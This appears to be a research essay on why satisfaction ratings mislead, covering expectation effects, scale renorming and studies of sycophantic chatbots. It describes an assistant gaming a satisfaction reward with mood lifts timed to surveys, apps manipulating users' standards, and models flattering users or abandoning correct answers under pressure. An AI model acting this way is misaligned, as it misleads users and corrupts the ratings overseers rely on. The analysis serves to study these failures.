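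These effects faded fast. A pound won five choices earlier had about 8% of the effect of a pound just won. Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern in 18,420 people who played an unpaid version on their phones. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) reported that happiness followed how surprising a win was, given the chance of winning, more closely than how its size compared with what was expected.

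Rutledge and colleagues suggest that an airline could make passengers happier about a delay by first lowering their expectations. Before announcing a one-hour delay, it could announce a 50% chance of a six-hour delay, and the one-hour delay would then come as good news. Suppose the expected outcome has a weight of a = 0.4, and the difference between the actual and expected outcomes has a weight of b = 1. If passengers think the delay will be either one hour or six, with equal probability, they expect 3.5 hours. The total effect of the two announcements is then 0.4 × (−3.5) + 1 × (3.5 − 1) = 1.1, a gain.

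However, this calculation gives the warning only the smaller weight, even though the warning is itself a bad surprise for passengers who expected to leave on time. Counting it at full weight makes the total −3.5 + 2.5 = −1, the same as for a plain announcement of a one-hour delay. The airline could still get higher scores by handing out a questionnaire just after the good news, when the shock of the warning had begun to fade, although passengers would lose an hour either way.

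### Calling a chatbot a toddler

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a modest description raises the ratings of an AI system. The researchers asked 140 people to plan a trip from Montreal with a chatbot that was really one of five hired customer-support workers. Some participants read that the bot was modelled on a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, and others that it was modelled on a trained professional or a shrewd travel executive. A control group got no description. The workers did not know which description, if any, each participant had read. In a separate experiment, 80 other people each read one of the four descriptions and rated how willing they would be to try the bot.

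| Average rating (1–5) | Described as less competent | Described as more competent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to try it (separate group) | 1.50 | 2.95 |

The low descriptions improved ratings after use, as contrast predicts, but halved people's willingness to try the bot. Underselling the bot slightly may not be enough to improve ratings. When Khadpe and colleagues compared five levels of competence, willingness to keep using the bot was 4.42 when it was described as a toddler and between 3.35 and 3.55 when it was described as a young student, recent graduate or professional. The only reliable differences were between the toddler description and others, and each group had only about 20 people.

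A newer experiment with real language models suggests the opposite. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models for three tasks: recreating a picture, writing to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. A web page first introduced the model. A third of the participants saw an accurate description, another third saw a description of a stronger model, and the rest saw a description of a weaker one.

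Before using the model, the oversold group rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group at 4.79. The difference narrowed with use but did not close, even though the undersold group had better models on average, since nobody can undersell the weakest model or oversell the strongest. The quality of the finished work depended on the model, not on its description. But changes in people's impressions of the model were strongly related to whether it had met their expectations, and showed no clear relation to the quality of the work.

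Other results suggest small effects or none. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people who believed an AI was helping them with a pointing task expected to do better, but their ratings afterwards were no different. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of chatbot search, found a correlation of only 0.17 between satisfaction and the share of answers that exceeded expectations.

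These findings may be compatible. Expecting a toddler and getting a competent human is a much bigger surprise than getting a chatbot slightly better than expected. It is also easier to tell whether one has booked a flight than whether a program is intelligent, and assimilation can have a larger effect when quality is hard to judge. The wording of the question probably matters too. On the acronym task, the undersold group was more likely to report that the model had exceeded expectations (2.37 against 2.06 on a three-point scale), though this may be because their models were better. A company that asks "Did we meet your expectations?" may therefore get higher ratings by underselling, and one that asks "How intelligent was the assistant?" by overselling. A company running A/B tests could find out which works without knowing in advance.

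### Honest forecasts and low promises

Lowering someone's expectations can help them. If a surgeon tells a patient that her knee will ache for six months, and it does, she can plan around the pain and won't mistake it for a complication. In the formula, an accurate expectation means e = q, so S = q and the score reflects quality alone. Rutledge told NPR (2014), "The best thing is for your expectations to be accurate." Warning people of a real risk may do little harm. *Don't try harder* found that telling customers in advance about possible service failures did not reduce satisfaction when nothing went wrong.

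Strategic underpromising means forecasting a worse result than one expects. A plumber who expects to arrive at two says four, and the customer is delighted when he turns up early. Under the formula, his satisfaction score rises by half the difference between what he promised and what he delivered. This is a gap in the sense used here because the repair is no better. The customer may even be worse off, since she might have rearranged her afternoon to be home at four. A deliberately low forecast can be hard to prove, because a plumber who is merely cautious may give the same estimate.

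A service can also persuade people that nothing better is available, which changes how they think it compares with the alternatives. According to TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory*, meeting a low expectation is unlikely to satisfy people, and researchers have proposed other standards of comparison, such as desires, ideals, fairness and past experience. A tenant may expect her landlord to ignore a leak and still be angry, because she knows that her sister's landlord fixes things. If he convinces her that all landlords are like him, she may become more content and stop looking for another flat. A chatbot could do similar harm by telling someone with back pain that nothing more can be done. A doctor may truthfully say the same, so such a claim should be judged by whether it is true and whether the speaker has good reason to believe it. A false claim of this kind does more damage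 than a low forecast, because it can keep people from finding help long after they have filled in the questionnaire.

### When people cannot walk away

Competition limits how far a company can lower expectations. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people try a service that promises a lot and rate it 3.6 on average, while only 200 try it when it promises little and rate it 4.0. A company that depends on sales will want the 600 customers, but a manager whose bonus depends on the average rating will want to promise little.

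The limit doesn't apply when people have to use the service. Patients of the only clinic in town can't go elsewhere after reading a discouraging leaflet, and employees can't switch if their firm has chosen their chatbot. Khadpe and colleagues paid participants to use a bot after describing it to them, so the participants' ratings after use are better evidence about people who have to use a service than about people who can choose.

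Lowering expectations is also less likely to drive people away once they have started using a product. Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting people with a description that implies competence, then lowering expectations as soon as they start, for example by having the bot explain that it is still learning. A subscriber who has paid for the year is unlikely to leave over that. The explanation is honest if the bot is unreliable, but a company could also use it for a reliable bot. Within a conversation, a chatbot could open each answer by calling the question unusually hard, so that an ordinary answer seems impressive. It could also lower expectations without making an explicit forecast. *From Rights to Rites* (2026), on smart-home AI, argues that designers shape expectations through default settings, tone and what they choose to disclose.

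Underpromising is also limited in long relationships, because people learn. If a plumber always comes two hours earlier than he said, his regular customers will stop believing his estimates. A new promise may also have little effect on people with years of experience of a service. Favero, Walker and Zhang (2025), in *A dynamic study of citizen satisfaction*, questioned 654 people in Hong Kong four times and found their attitudes fairly stable. Underpromising should therefore work best on people who have no alternative and who are either new to a service or can't easily judge what they got.

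### Contentment with little

Some people expect little because they have had little, without any company having planned it. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable as the model for adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they can't have. He distinguished these preferences, which form without the person choosing or noticing them, from deliberate changes to one's own desires. The woman who learned in therapy to stop comparing herself with her sister chose to change her standard.

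The economist Amartya Sen's case against judging lives by satisfaction centred on people in lasting poverty, such as landless labourers or wives with no say in their own households. He argued that they often learn to take pleasure in small mercies because constant grief would be unbearable. He cited a survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after the famine, in which far fewer widows than widowers reported poor health, although he saw no reason to think the widows were healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in India who had accepted lower pay than men, or violence from their husbands, as the way things were.

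The argument starts from the psychological claim that people with few options often lower their standards to fit them. If so, a high satisfaction score may reflect low standards or a good life, and two people with the same score may live very differently. The argument also relies on the value judgment that some of what the poorer person lacks, such as health or safety, would make her life better even if she doesn't miss it. If both claims hold, contentment with little is poor evidence that a life is going well.

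The claim about value is the one most open to dispute. Someone who thinks wellbeing consists in satisfaction with one's life will reject it, at least when the satisfied person is well informed. A hedonist will count the labourer's pleasure in small mercies as real, but can still doubt her score because she may be understating pain she takes for granted. A hedonist can also think that the labourer would enjoy life more with better food and a safe home. The evidence that standards adapt doesn't settle how much of her reported contentment comes from a change in how she feels and how much from a change in how she answers.

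The main objection to discounting reported satisfaction as "adapted" is that it disrespects people's own judgment. A labourer who says she is satisfied knows her life far better than a professor who says she isn't. She may value her family or her faith more than income, or have sensibly made peace with what she can't change, like a middle-aged pianist who gives up hope of a concert career. Discounting such answers also lets officials dismiss any they find inconvenient, which they can use to justify almost any interference.

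This is a good objection to overriding what people want, but the argument about evidence doesn't require overriding anyone. One can believe the labourer when she says she is content without concluding that she has no use for a clinic. A more respectful way to find out is to tell her what is available, offer it on fair terms and let her decide. If she declines after seeing what it involves, the case for calling her preference adaptive is weaker, though habit or fear of her husband might also explain her choice.

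The objection is also a weak defense for an organization that has lowered people's expectations itself. If a clinic knows of another treatment but tells patients that none exists, it can't defend its high scores by appealing to respect for the patients' judgment, because it withheld information they needed to make that judgment.

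## How respondents adapt and change their use of the scale

A labourer who has grown content with little may feel better than she once did, or she may feel the same but rate her life more highly. The same uncertainty arises whenever people rate their lives more than once. After a change for better or worse, their feelings can drift back towards their old level, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. People can also change their standards, their priorities or their idea of what the question means, which health researchers call response shift. Both can produce the same scores, but response shift can change people's answers without changing how they feel.

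### Fading feelings and moving standards

Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, illustrates hedonic adaptation with a person whose forearm is permanently scarred by a burn. Their satisfaction score drops from 7 to 3, then returns to 7 over the next two yearly surveys as they get used to the scar and stop minding how others react. The final 7 is accurate because the scar no longer distresses them.

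Adaptation is often incomplete. As Prati and Senik (2026) point out in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues found that people paralysed in accidents rated themselves significantly less happy than a comparison group, though still above the midpoint of the scale. People commonly but mistakenly cite the study as proof that accident victims soon recover their old happiness.

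Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz distinguished three kinds of response shift in 1999, and *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of each. Recalibration is a change in a person's internal standard. A man rates his back pain 5, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After an attack of kidney pain, he rates it 3, although his back hurts as much as before. Reprioritization is a change in what matters most to the person. After a car crash that permanently limits her movement, a woman may give more weight to her friendships and less to her physical abilities when she judges her quality of life. Reconceptualization is a change in what the person understands the question to be about. Someone who once thought of exhaustion as purely physical may start to count it as part of mental health after going through depression.

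Recalibration makes reports a worse guide to wellbeing on any theory of wellbeing, because people come to use the same number for different levels of wellbeing at different times. This is scale renorming. Reprioritization is less clear-cut. If the woman has good friends and now judges her life mainly by those friendships, a life satisfaction theorist may say her life really is going better than it would have under her old priorities.

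It can be hard to tell whether a respondent has adapted or has changed how they use the scale. Fabian retells the case of a man in chemotherapy whom researchers asked whether his condition limited his hobbies. He said that gardening had become very difficult and answered "quite a bit". Four weeks later he could no longer garden at all, had taken up reading, and answered "a little". He may have discovered that he enjoys reading as much as gardening, or he may have stopped counting gardening as a hobby.

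### Three histories of 6, 6, 6

Prati and Senik describe scale renorming with a formula:

report = (h − k) / d

Here h is the person's wellbeing in points of their original scale, k is how many points the bottom of the scale has moved up, and d is the factor by which the scale has stretched. At the start, k is 0 and d is 1. If the scale then stretches by a tenth, a person whose wellbeing is 8 reports 7.3. If the whole scale instead moves up by two points, the same person reports 6.

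Suppose Maria rates her life every January and answers 6 three years running. At least three histories fit.

| What happened | Wellbeing each January | What a 10 stands for | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing improved | 6, 6, 6 | 10, 10, 10 | 6, 6, 6 |
| An improvement faded | 6, 6, 6 (7.5 in the first spring) | 10, 10, 10 | 6, 6, 6 |
| A stricter scale hid an improvement | 6, 7.5, 7.5 | 10, 12.5, 12.5 | 6, 6, 6 |

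In the second history, Maria started a better job in February, enjoyed it all spring and was used to it by the next January. In the third, the job made her permanently happier, but her new colleagues also showed her how pleasant a life can be, so she now reserves a 10 for a better life than she did before.

Asking her every month would rule out the first history but might not separate the other two. If her standards took some months to rise, her reports in both of those histories would go up to 7.5 in the spring and then fall back to 6. Each report is one number that depends on three unknowns, so almost any path of wellbeing fits the reports if her use of the scale changes to match.

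The same problem arises with national averages. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that average reported happiness had stayed flat through decades of economic growth, although richer people report being happier than poorer people at any one time. He attributed this to a form of hedonic adaptation, in which people's aspirations rise with their incomes and cancel the gain in feeling. The rival explanation is that people do feel better but rate the same feeling lower than they used to. Prati and Senik write that no study has definitively separated the two. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* describes a similar puzzle in medicine, where patients recovering from surgery reported no improvement.

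### Looking for something that stays fixed

To separate Maria's histories, a researcher needs something that stays the same while her scale moves. One candidate is her own past. In 1979, George Howard and colleagues studied a training course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet said in interviews that the course had helped. Howard suspected that it had changed their idea of what counts as dogmatic, and proposed the "then-test":

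1. People rate themselves before the course.
2. They rate themselves again afterwards.
3. Immediately after that, they rate how they were before the course, looking back.

The estimated improvement is the difference between the second and third ratings, and the estimated change in standards is the difference between the first and third. In the third history, Maria would look back and rate her first January 4.8, because 6 / 1.25 = 4.8. Her present rating of 6 is then an improvement of 1.2 points on her new scale, or 1.5 on her old one.

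The then-test assumes that people remember how they felt and judge both moments by one standard. Fabian describes an experiment by Ross in which students took a study-skills course that did not improve their skills. At the end they rated themselves 6 out of 10, as they had at the start, but remembered starting at 4, presumably because they thought a course ought to help. Easterlin supposed that people asked about their past satisfaction recall their old circumstances and judge them by what they want now. If so, Maria might make a similar mistake in the second history and give her first January a 4.8, even though she is no happier now than she was then.

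Prati and Senik tried to measure the memory error so that they could subtract it. They asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to rate that same moment from memory. People's standards should hardly change in two weeks, so they attributed the average difference of 0.12 points to memory. They then assumed that the error would be no larger over five years. To support this, they asked 557 people in Britain to recall their income, and found the same average error after two years as after one. But memories of satisfaction may behave differently, because income is a fact people can look up.

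Prati and Senik applied this correction to surveys from 1959 to 2008 in which Americans rated their present lives and their lives five years earlier. Reported satisfaction showed no clear trend within any one series of surveys. But the corrected average in the last five years was about two and a half times its 1959 level if only the top of the scale rose, and about double if the whole scale moved up. These very large increases depend on chaining nine five-year comparisons, so small memory errors add up. Prati and Senik still find a clear rise if the error is 0.6 points instead of 0.12. On their figures, though, the increase would shrink from about six points to less than two if the whole scale moved.

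Renorming can also hide losses. Average reported satisfaction in Ukraine was the same in 2023 as in 2018, before Russia's full-scale invasion, apparently because people had come to give the same score when they were less satisfied. With the same correction, the average falls substantially between those years.

Vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people, can also serve as a fixed point. Respondents rate the fictional person's satisfaction as well as their own. If Maria rates a character called Anna 6 one year and 5 the next, Maria's standards have probably become stricter by a point, so an unchanged 6 for herself means she feels better. In one study that Fabian cites, this kind of correction moved Denmark from first to fifth among ten European countries. Harrison (2025) explains in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* that vignettes work only if people picture the same Anna and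 judge her on the scale they use for themselves. With calibration questions, respondents instead rate something simpler, such as the brightness of a light. Everyone then rates the same thing, but researchers have to assume that people who use low numbers for lights also use low numbers for their lives. Few long-running surveys include either kind of question.

A simpler use of memory is to ask people whether they are more satisfied than a year ago, less satisfied or about the same. If Maria gives two 6s in a row but says she is more satisfied, her scale has presumably become stricter. She has to remember only the direction of the change, so researchers learn less about its size. Kaiser, in *Using Memories to Assess the Intrapersonal Comparability of Wellbeing Reports*, used such memories from a British panel and found that unemployment and widowhood had especially strong effects on how people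 used the scale. But correcting for these effects seldom changed whether a life circumstance appeared to raise or lower satisfaction. Prati compared such memories with yearly scores from over 27,000 Britons and found widespread contradictions, some of which came from faulty recall.

Harrison's own method uses major life events. If losing a job lowers satisfaction by 2 points on the original scale, it will lower the reported score by only 1.3 once the scale has stretched by half. Harrison looked at unemployment, widowhood, separation, new partnerships and moving in together in about 650,000 German survey answers from 1991 to 2022. The average effect of these events on reported satisfaction fell by about 35%, as it would if the scale had stretched. The method assumes that the events matter as much as they used to. Separation may carry less stigma than in 1991, though Harrison partly allows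 for this by adjusting for how common single people are in each region and age group. The method also can't detect a scale that moves up without stretching, because a loss of 2 points would still be reported as 2.

### How much renorming matters

Fabian thinks that renorming is serious enough to make satisfaction scores unreliable for tracking social progress or weighing the costs and benefits of policies. One of his examples is a lottery that gives some Tongans visas to move to New Zealand. Winners who moved typically had meaningfully higher real incomes. On a ladder from poorest to richest, they placed themselves no higher than the losers who had stayed in Tonga, yet they said they stood 0.75 rungs higher than when they had lived in Tonga themselves. The ladder measures perceived wealth, not satisfaction, but satisfaction scores could hide an improvement in the same way.

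Fabian also surveyed 278 students and 1,050 other Australians. They drew a line showing their satisfaction over the past ten years, then gave a score for the present and the score they would have given ten years ago. One person drew a line that rose by 4.5 points but gave scores that fell by 4. In total, 13.6% gave answers that could indicate renorming. Under his strictest definition, a line that moved at least 7 points with no change in the scores, the figure was 1.5%. Fabian argues that bad memory can't explain the mismatches, because it should distort the line and the scores alike. He acknowledges that the mismatches don't prove renorming, since he didn't ask respondents what the numbers meant to them, and some may have been careless.

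Other researchers mostly find modest effects. Fabian cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies of patients, in which response shifts were generally small and went in different directions. He argues that even small errors can distort a comparison between two policies, and may add up over the years.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, raise a different objection, which would hold even if everyone always used the scale in the same way. Scores give the order of people's happiness but not the distances between them. Suppose everyone in group A answers 6, while half of group B answer 3 and half answer 8. Group A has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. But if people who answer 8 are twice as happy as those who answer 6, so that answers of 3, 6 and 8 correspond to true values of 3, 6 and 12, group B has the higher average, 7.5 against 6. Bond and Lang examined nine prominent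 areas of happiness research and found that none met the conditions needed to rule out such reversals.

The best evidence against this worry is Kaiser and Oswald's finding that as people's satisfaction rises, their likelihood of leaving a home, partner or job falls in nearly a straight line. Allowing the line to curve explained little more. If an 8 were twice as good as a 6, one might expect a sharp bend. This evidence is indirect, since the link between feelings and actions could also be curved, in a way that offsets a curve in how people report their feelings. It also doesn't bear much on slow renorming, because Kaiser and Oswald adjusted for anything that moved everybody's answers in a given year. A whole country could therefore grade more strictly each decade without affecting their results.

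The two sides overlap. Kaiser also co-wrote *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024), which uses long interviews about how people arrive at their answers to challenge standard assumptions, including that the steps of the scale are evenly spaced. Benjamin and colleagues are enthusiastic about satisfaction data but point out that almost every use of it has to assume away differences in how people answer, and they expect that using it in policy will require more data and research. It seems reasonable to trust scores for comparing the same people over a year or two, but not for measuring progress over half a century.

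### Rewarding short boosts over lasting gains

Renorming affects which kind of help earns the most for a system rewarded for higher scores. Suppose an assistant's reward each month is the number of points by which a user's satisfaction score exceeds its starting level. The assistant can help the user get out of debt, which permanently raises wellbeing by 2 points. If the user's standards rise to cancel half of the remaining increase in the score every month, the assistant earns 2, then 1, then 0.5, and just under 4 in total over a year. Alternatively, it can cheer the user up right before each monthly question, which adds 1 point to the score each time and earns 12 over the year, although the effect wears off by the evening.

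The user would be far better off without the debt. Two extra points of wellbeing over twelve months come to 24, so the gap is about −20 and most of the benefit goes unrewarded. If the user's feelings faded by half each month and their standards stayed the same, the low reward would be accurate, at least for a hedonist, because being out of debt would soon feel normal. Even then, helping with the debt would do more for the user than twelve lifts in mood that each last a few hours. The monthly halving is invented and probably too fast. If standards didn't move at all, helping with the debt would earn a reward of 24, far more than the mood lifts would.

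Asking people later lets a passing mood wear off, but it also gives their standards more time to rise through renorming, so a late score may undervalue lasting help.

A system can also raise its scores by resetting people's standards at the right moment. The man with back pain gave a better score after his kidney pain, although nobody had treated his back. An app might get a similar result by asking users to recall the worst month of their lives just before they rate their current life. If this moves the bottom of the scale down by two points and leaves the top where it was, a user who would have rated their life 6 now rates it (6 + 2) / 1.2 = 6.7. Unlike a company that lowers expectations of its own service, the app makes no promises and changes only what a zero means. A service could also let its quality slip for a few months, wait for customers to get used to it, and get high scores when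 it restores the old standard.

Someone who knows about renorming might reward the system for the improvement people report when they look back. A coaching app can then increase the reported improvement by convincing users that they were doing badly when they signed up. Ross's students came to a similar belief about their own starting point without any persuasion.

### Five days with a chatbot

People's opinions of a chatbot can change quickly with use. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. One received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, one received a profile based on a questionnaire completed beforehand, and one received no information about the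 person. Participants rated the chatbot after every session, and the results cover the 992 who completed all five.

Ratings rose in all three groups. Perceived closeness to the chatbot went up by about 0.15 points per session, and perceived competence and usefulness by about 0.14 each. Participants noticed the personalization, but it made no clear difference to how high these ratings were or how fast they rose. Akbulut and colleagues therefore attribute the changes mainly to repeated exposure. They also describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues in which a chatbot's memory of past conversations made people more likely to see it as a friend, but did not make it more appealing or affect their social and emotional health.

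A developer who saw a personalized chatbot's ratings climb all week would need a comparison group using the ordinary version to learn that personalization wasn't the cause. The comparison wouldn't show why the ratings climbed. People may have learned to get better answers, grown fond of the chatbot, or started to use the scale more generously. Ratings of how appropriate the chatbot's replies were stayed flat, which counts against a general increase in generosity, since that should have raised them too. Some of the rise could also be a selection effect, because about one in ten participants dropped out, and they may have been warming to the chatbot less.

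After the five days, participants also found it more acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot (up by 0.47 points) and to tell it intimate things (up by 0.74). The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so part of the increase may come from answering the same questions twice. But a change in what people consider acceptable could raise later ratings even if the chatbot stayed the same.

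By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. In two of the three groups, comfort with asking people had fallen since the start. It had not fallen in the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire, perhaps because that chatbot seemed more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend. A chatbot that makes human advice less appealing could look better by comparison, and its satisfaction score would not measure the harm to the user's friendships. Akbulut and colleagues connect the result with a recent study in which people who kept using a flattering AI found human company less satisfying over time.

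## Flattery and agreement in ratings of AI answers

People may enjoy a flattering AI more than their friends' company, and may rate its answers highly because it flatters them. Sycophancy is an AI system's unwarranted agreement with a user or unwarranted praise of them. Users are often right and some of their work is good, so researchers have to separate sycophancy from deserved agreement and praise before they can tell whether sycophancy raises ratings.

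### Agreement, endorsement and praise

The simplest form of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim. For example, a chatbot says the capital of France is Paris, the user insists it is Nice, and the chatbot apologizes and agrees. Changing an answer is reasonable if the user has offered evidence or a good argument, so researchers test for sycophancy by pressing a model to accept wrong answers. Naveed and Fain (2026) did this with GPT-5.4-mini in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. Under repeated challenges, the model was accurate 59.6% of the time with no special instructions, 81.9% when told to put accuracy before agreement, and 8.7% when told to put agreement first.

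A chatbot can also endorse what a person has done. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, count this as "social sycophancy", which is harder to detect because there is usually no fact to check. It can even involve contradicting the user, as when someone writes that they think they did something wrong and the chatbot replies, as they hoped, that they did what was right for them. An endorsement is warranted if a fair-minded outsider who had heard both sides would give it, but a chatbot has normally heard only one. Researchers can test for unwarranted endorsement by describing the same quarrel to a model from each side in turn and seeing whether it clears both people of blame.

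Praise is warranted when the work is good. If a model praises a poem more once the user claims to have written it, the extra praise is flattery, because the poem hasn't changed.

Sympathy doesn't require flattery or agreement. A chatbot can recognize that a woman is hurt by her sister's remark without agreeing that the remark was malicious or that she was right to throw her sister out.

A chatbot can be sycophantic in one way and not in another. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) separately scores flattery, agreement, and how far the considerations a chatbot raises favour what the user was already inclined to do. For example, a chatbot that never compliments the user may still give someone who wants to quit their job five reasons to leave and one to stay.

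### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues compared the answers of 11 models with those of people. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so newer models may behave differently. They counted only answers that clearly approved or clearly disapproved of something the user had done or planned to do:

endorsement rate = approving answers / (approving answers + disapproving answers)

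On 3,027 requests for personal advice, people approved in 39% of cases, and the models' average approval rate was 48 percentage points higher. The paper's abstract gives the difference as "49% more often than humans". This is easy to misread as a relative increase, which would put the models' rate at only 58%.

The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only cases where the community had ruled against the poster. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the models had to give one of two verdicts, according to the 2025 preprint, so random guessing would also have favoured about half the posters. The comparison on personal advice is better evidence that models favour the user.

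A third set contained 6,560 statements about actions that could do harm, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The models approved of the action in 47% of them.

Models rarely expressed approval as a blunt "you're right". Stanford (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model's answer called his actions "unconventional" but attributed them to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. An answer like this can pass for a balanced assessment.

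Strangers on Reddit may be harsher than the people one would normally ask for advice, an issue Cheng and colleagues discuss in their reply to a letter in Science. They accept that the right human comparison depends on whether the AI is acting as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor or an assistant, and that users often expect one system to fill several of these roles. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because many people see AI as neutral, and paid online workers gave similar results. It is still unknown whether close friends would approve more often than strangers.

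### What agreement does to judgments and ratings

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that supported either the poster or the Reddit users' judgment, and wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version of the model that treated their actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, or to one that treated them as unreasonable and unacceptable.

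The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were when the AI took their side than when it took the other side. The trust questions used a 0 to 7 scale, and the others used a 1 to 7 scale.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
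| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When the AI took their side, participants were less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Their willingness was about 10% lower in the live chats, and 21% and 28% lower in the imagined conflicts. In the messages they wrote, 75% apologized or admitted fault when the AI had criticized them, compared with 50% when it had agreed with them. One possible reason is that the agreeing replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view.

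Yet people rated the replies that agreed with them about 9 to 15% higher in quality. The preprint covered only two of the three experiments and reported about 9% for both. People were also around 13% more likely to say they would return to the AI with similar questions.

Replies that took people's side swayed their judgments of the conflict, with no clear difference between a warm tone and a machine-like one. People rated a reply lower and trusted it less when they were told it came from an AI than when they believed a human had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

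These experiments compared approval with disapproval, with no neutral version. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the comparison AI in the imagined conflicts as critical but polite. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect people's dislike of criticism more than their liking for agreement. Cheng and colleagues add that people often took neutral replies as approval.

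In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault. The critical model disapproved of whatever the user had done, which is as unwarranted as automatic approval. Some participants may have been right not to apologize. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm, because outsiders had judged the poster to be in the wrong. All three experiments measured people's intentions just after the AI's reply, not whether they later made peace or were better off for it.

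A chatbot that always agrees with users could win a company's A/B tests even if users were usually right. Suppose they are right in 60 of every 100 conflicts they bring to it. A fair version agrees with users in those 60 and disagrees in the other 40, and each disagreement lowers its rating by 0.46 points, as in the live chats. Its average rating is then 0.4 × 0.46 = 0.18 points below that of the version that always agrees. The margin of error in the live-chat experiment implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 for the quality ratings, so an A/B test with about 1,000 users per version would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting the difference. The company would then keep the version that always agrees, which misleads users in 40 of every 100 conflicts.

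### How ordinary chatbots compare

Braden Hall and William Hart ran an experiment that included a popular chatbot with its normal settings, a condition Cheng and colleagues had left out. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose AI that agrees with them"). Each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one had no special instructions.

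People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. Hall and Hart took this as a sign of greater mental effort. But people may also write more when they have to defend themselves, and the feeling of having learned something is itself self-reported. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on both enjoyment and mental effort.

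Naveed and Fain also found that people responded to an ordinary chatbot much as they did to a sycophantic one. They instructed three versions of GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and left a fourth unchanged. In one study, 200 people debated policies such as a four-day working week with one of these versions. In another, 198 people got feedback on two emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the other three. They rated the ordinary version no differently from the two sycophantic ones, although the strongly sycophantic version had abandoned nearly all its correct answers in the accuracy test.

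The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used, so the objective version's lower ratings do not seem to reflect worse help, though its accuracy didn't improve the emails either. With about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could have missed modest differences. But if the pattern holds, making an ordinary chatbot less sycophantic would lower its ratings, while making it more sycophantic would do little to raise them.

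Some people still prefer a sycophantic AI after trying the alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who chose another AI to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

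Agreement does not always win higher ratings. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners worked on a technical problem with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and found both about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. A pleasant tone may have been enough for them. Even so, one participant rated the less sycophantic chatbot low on reliability because it had contradicted their theory, which was wrong but which they still believed when they filled in the questionnaire. People can penalize a chatbot for correcting them only if the correction fails to convince them, so ratings may be least reliable when users are most confident in a mistaken belief.

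### Ratings used in training

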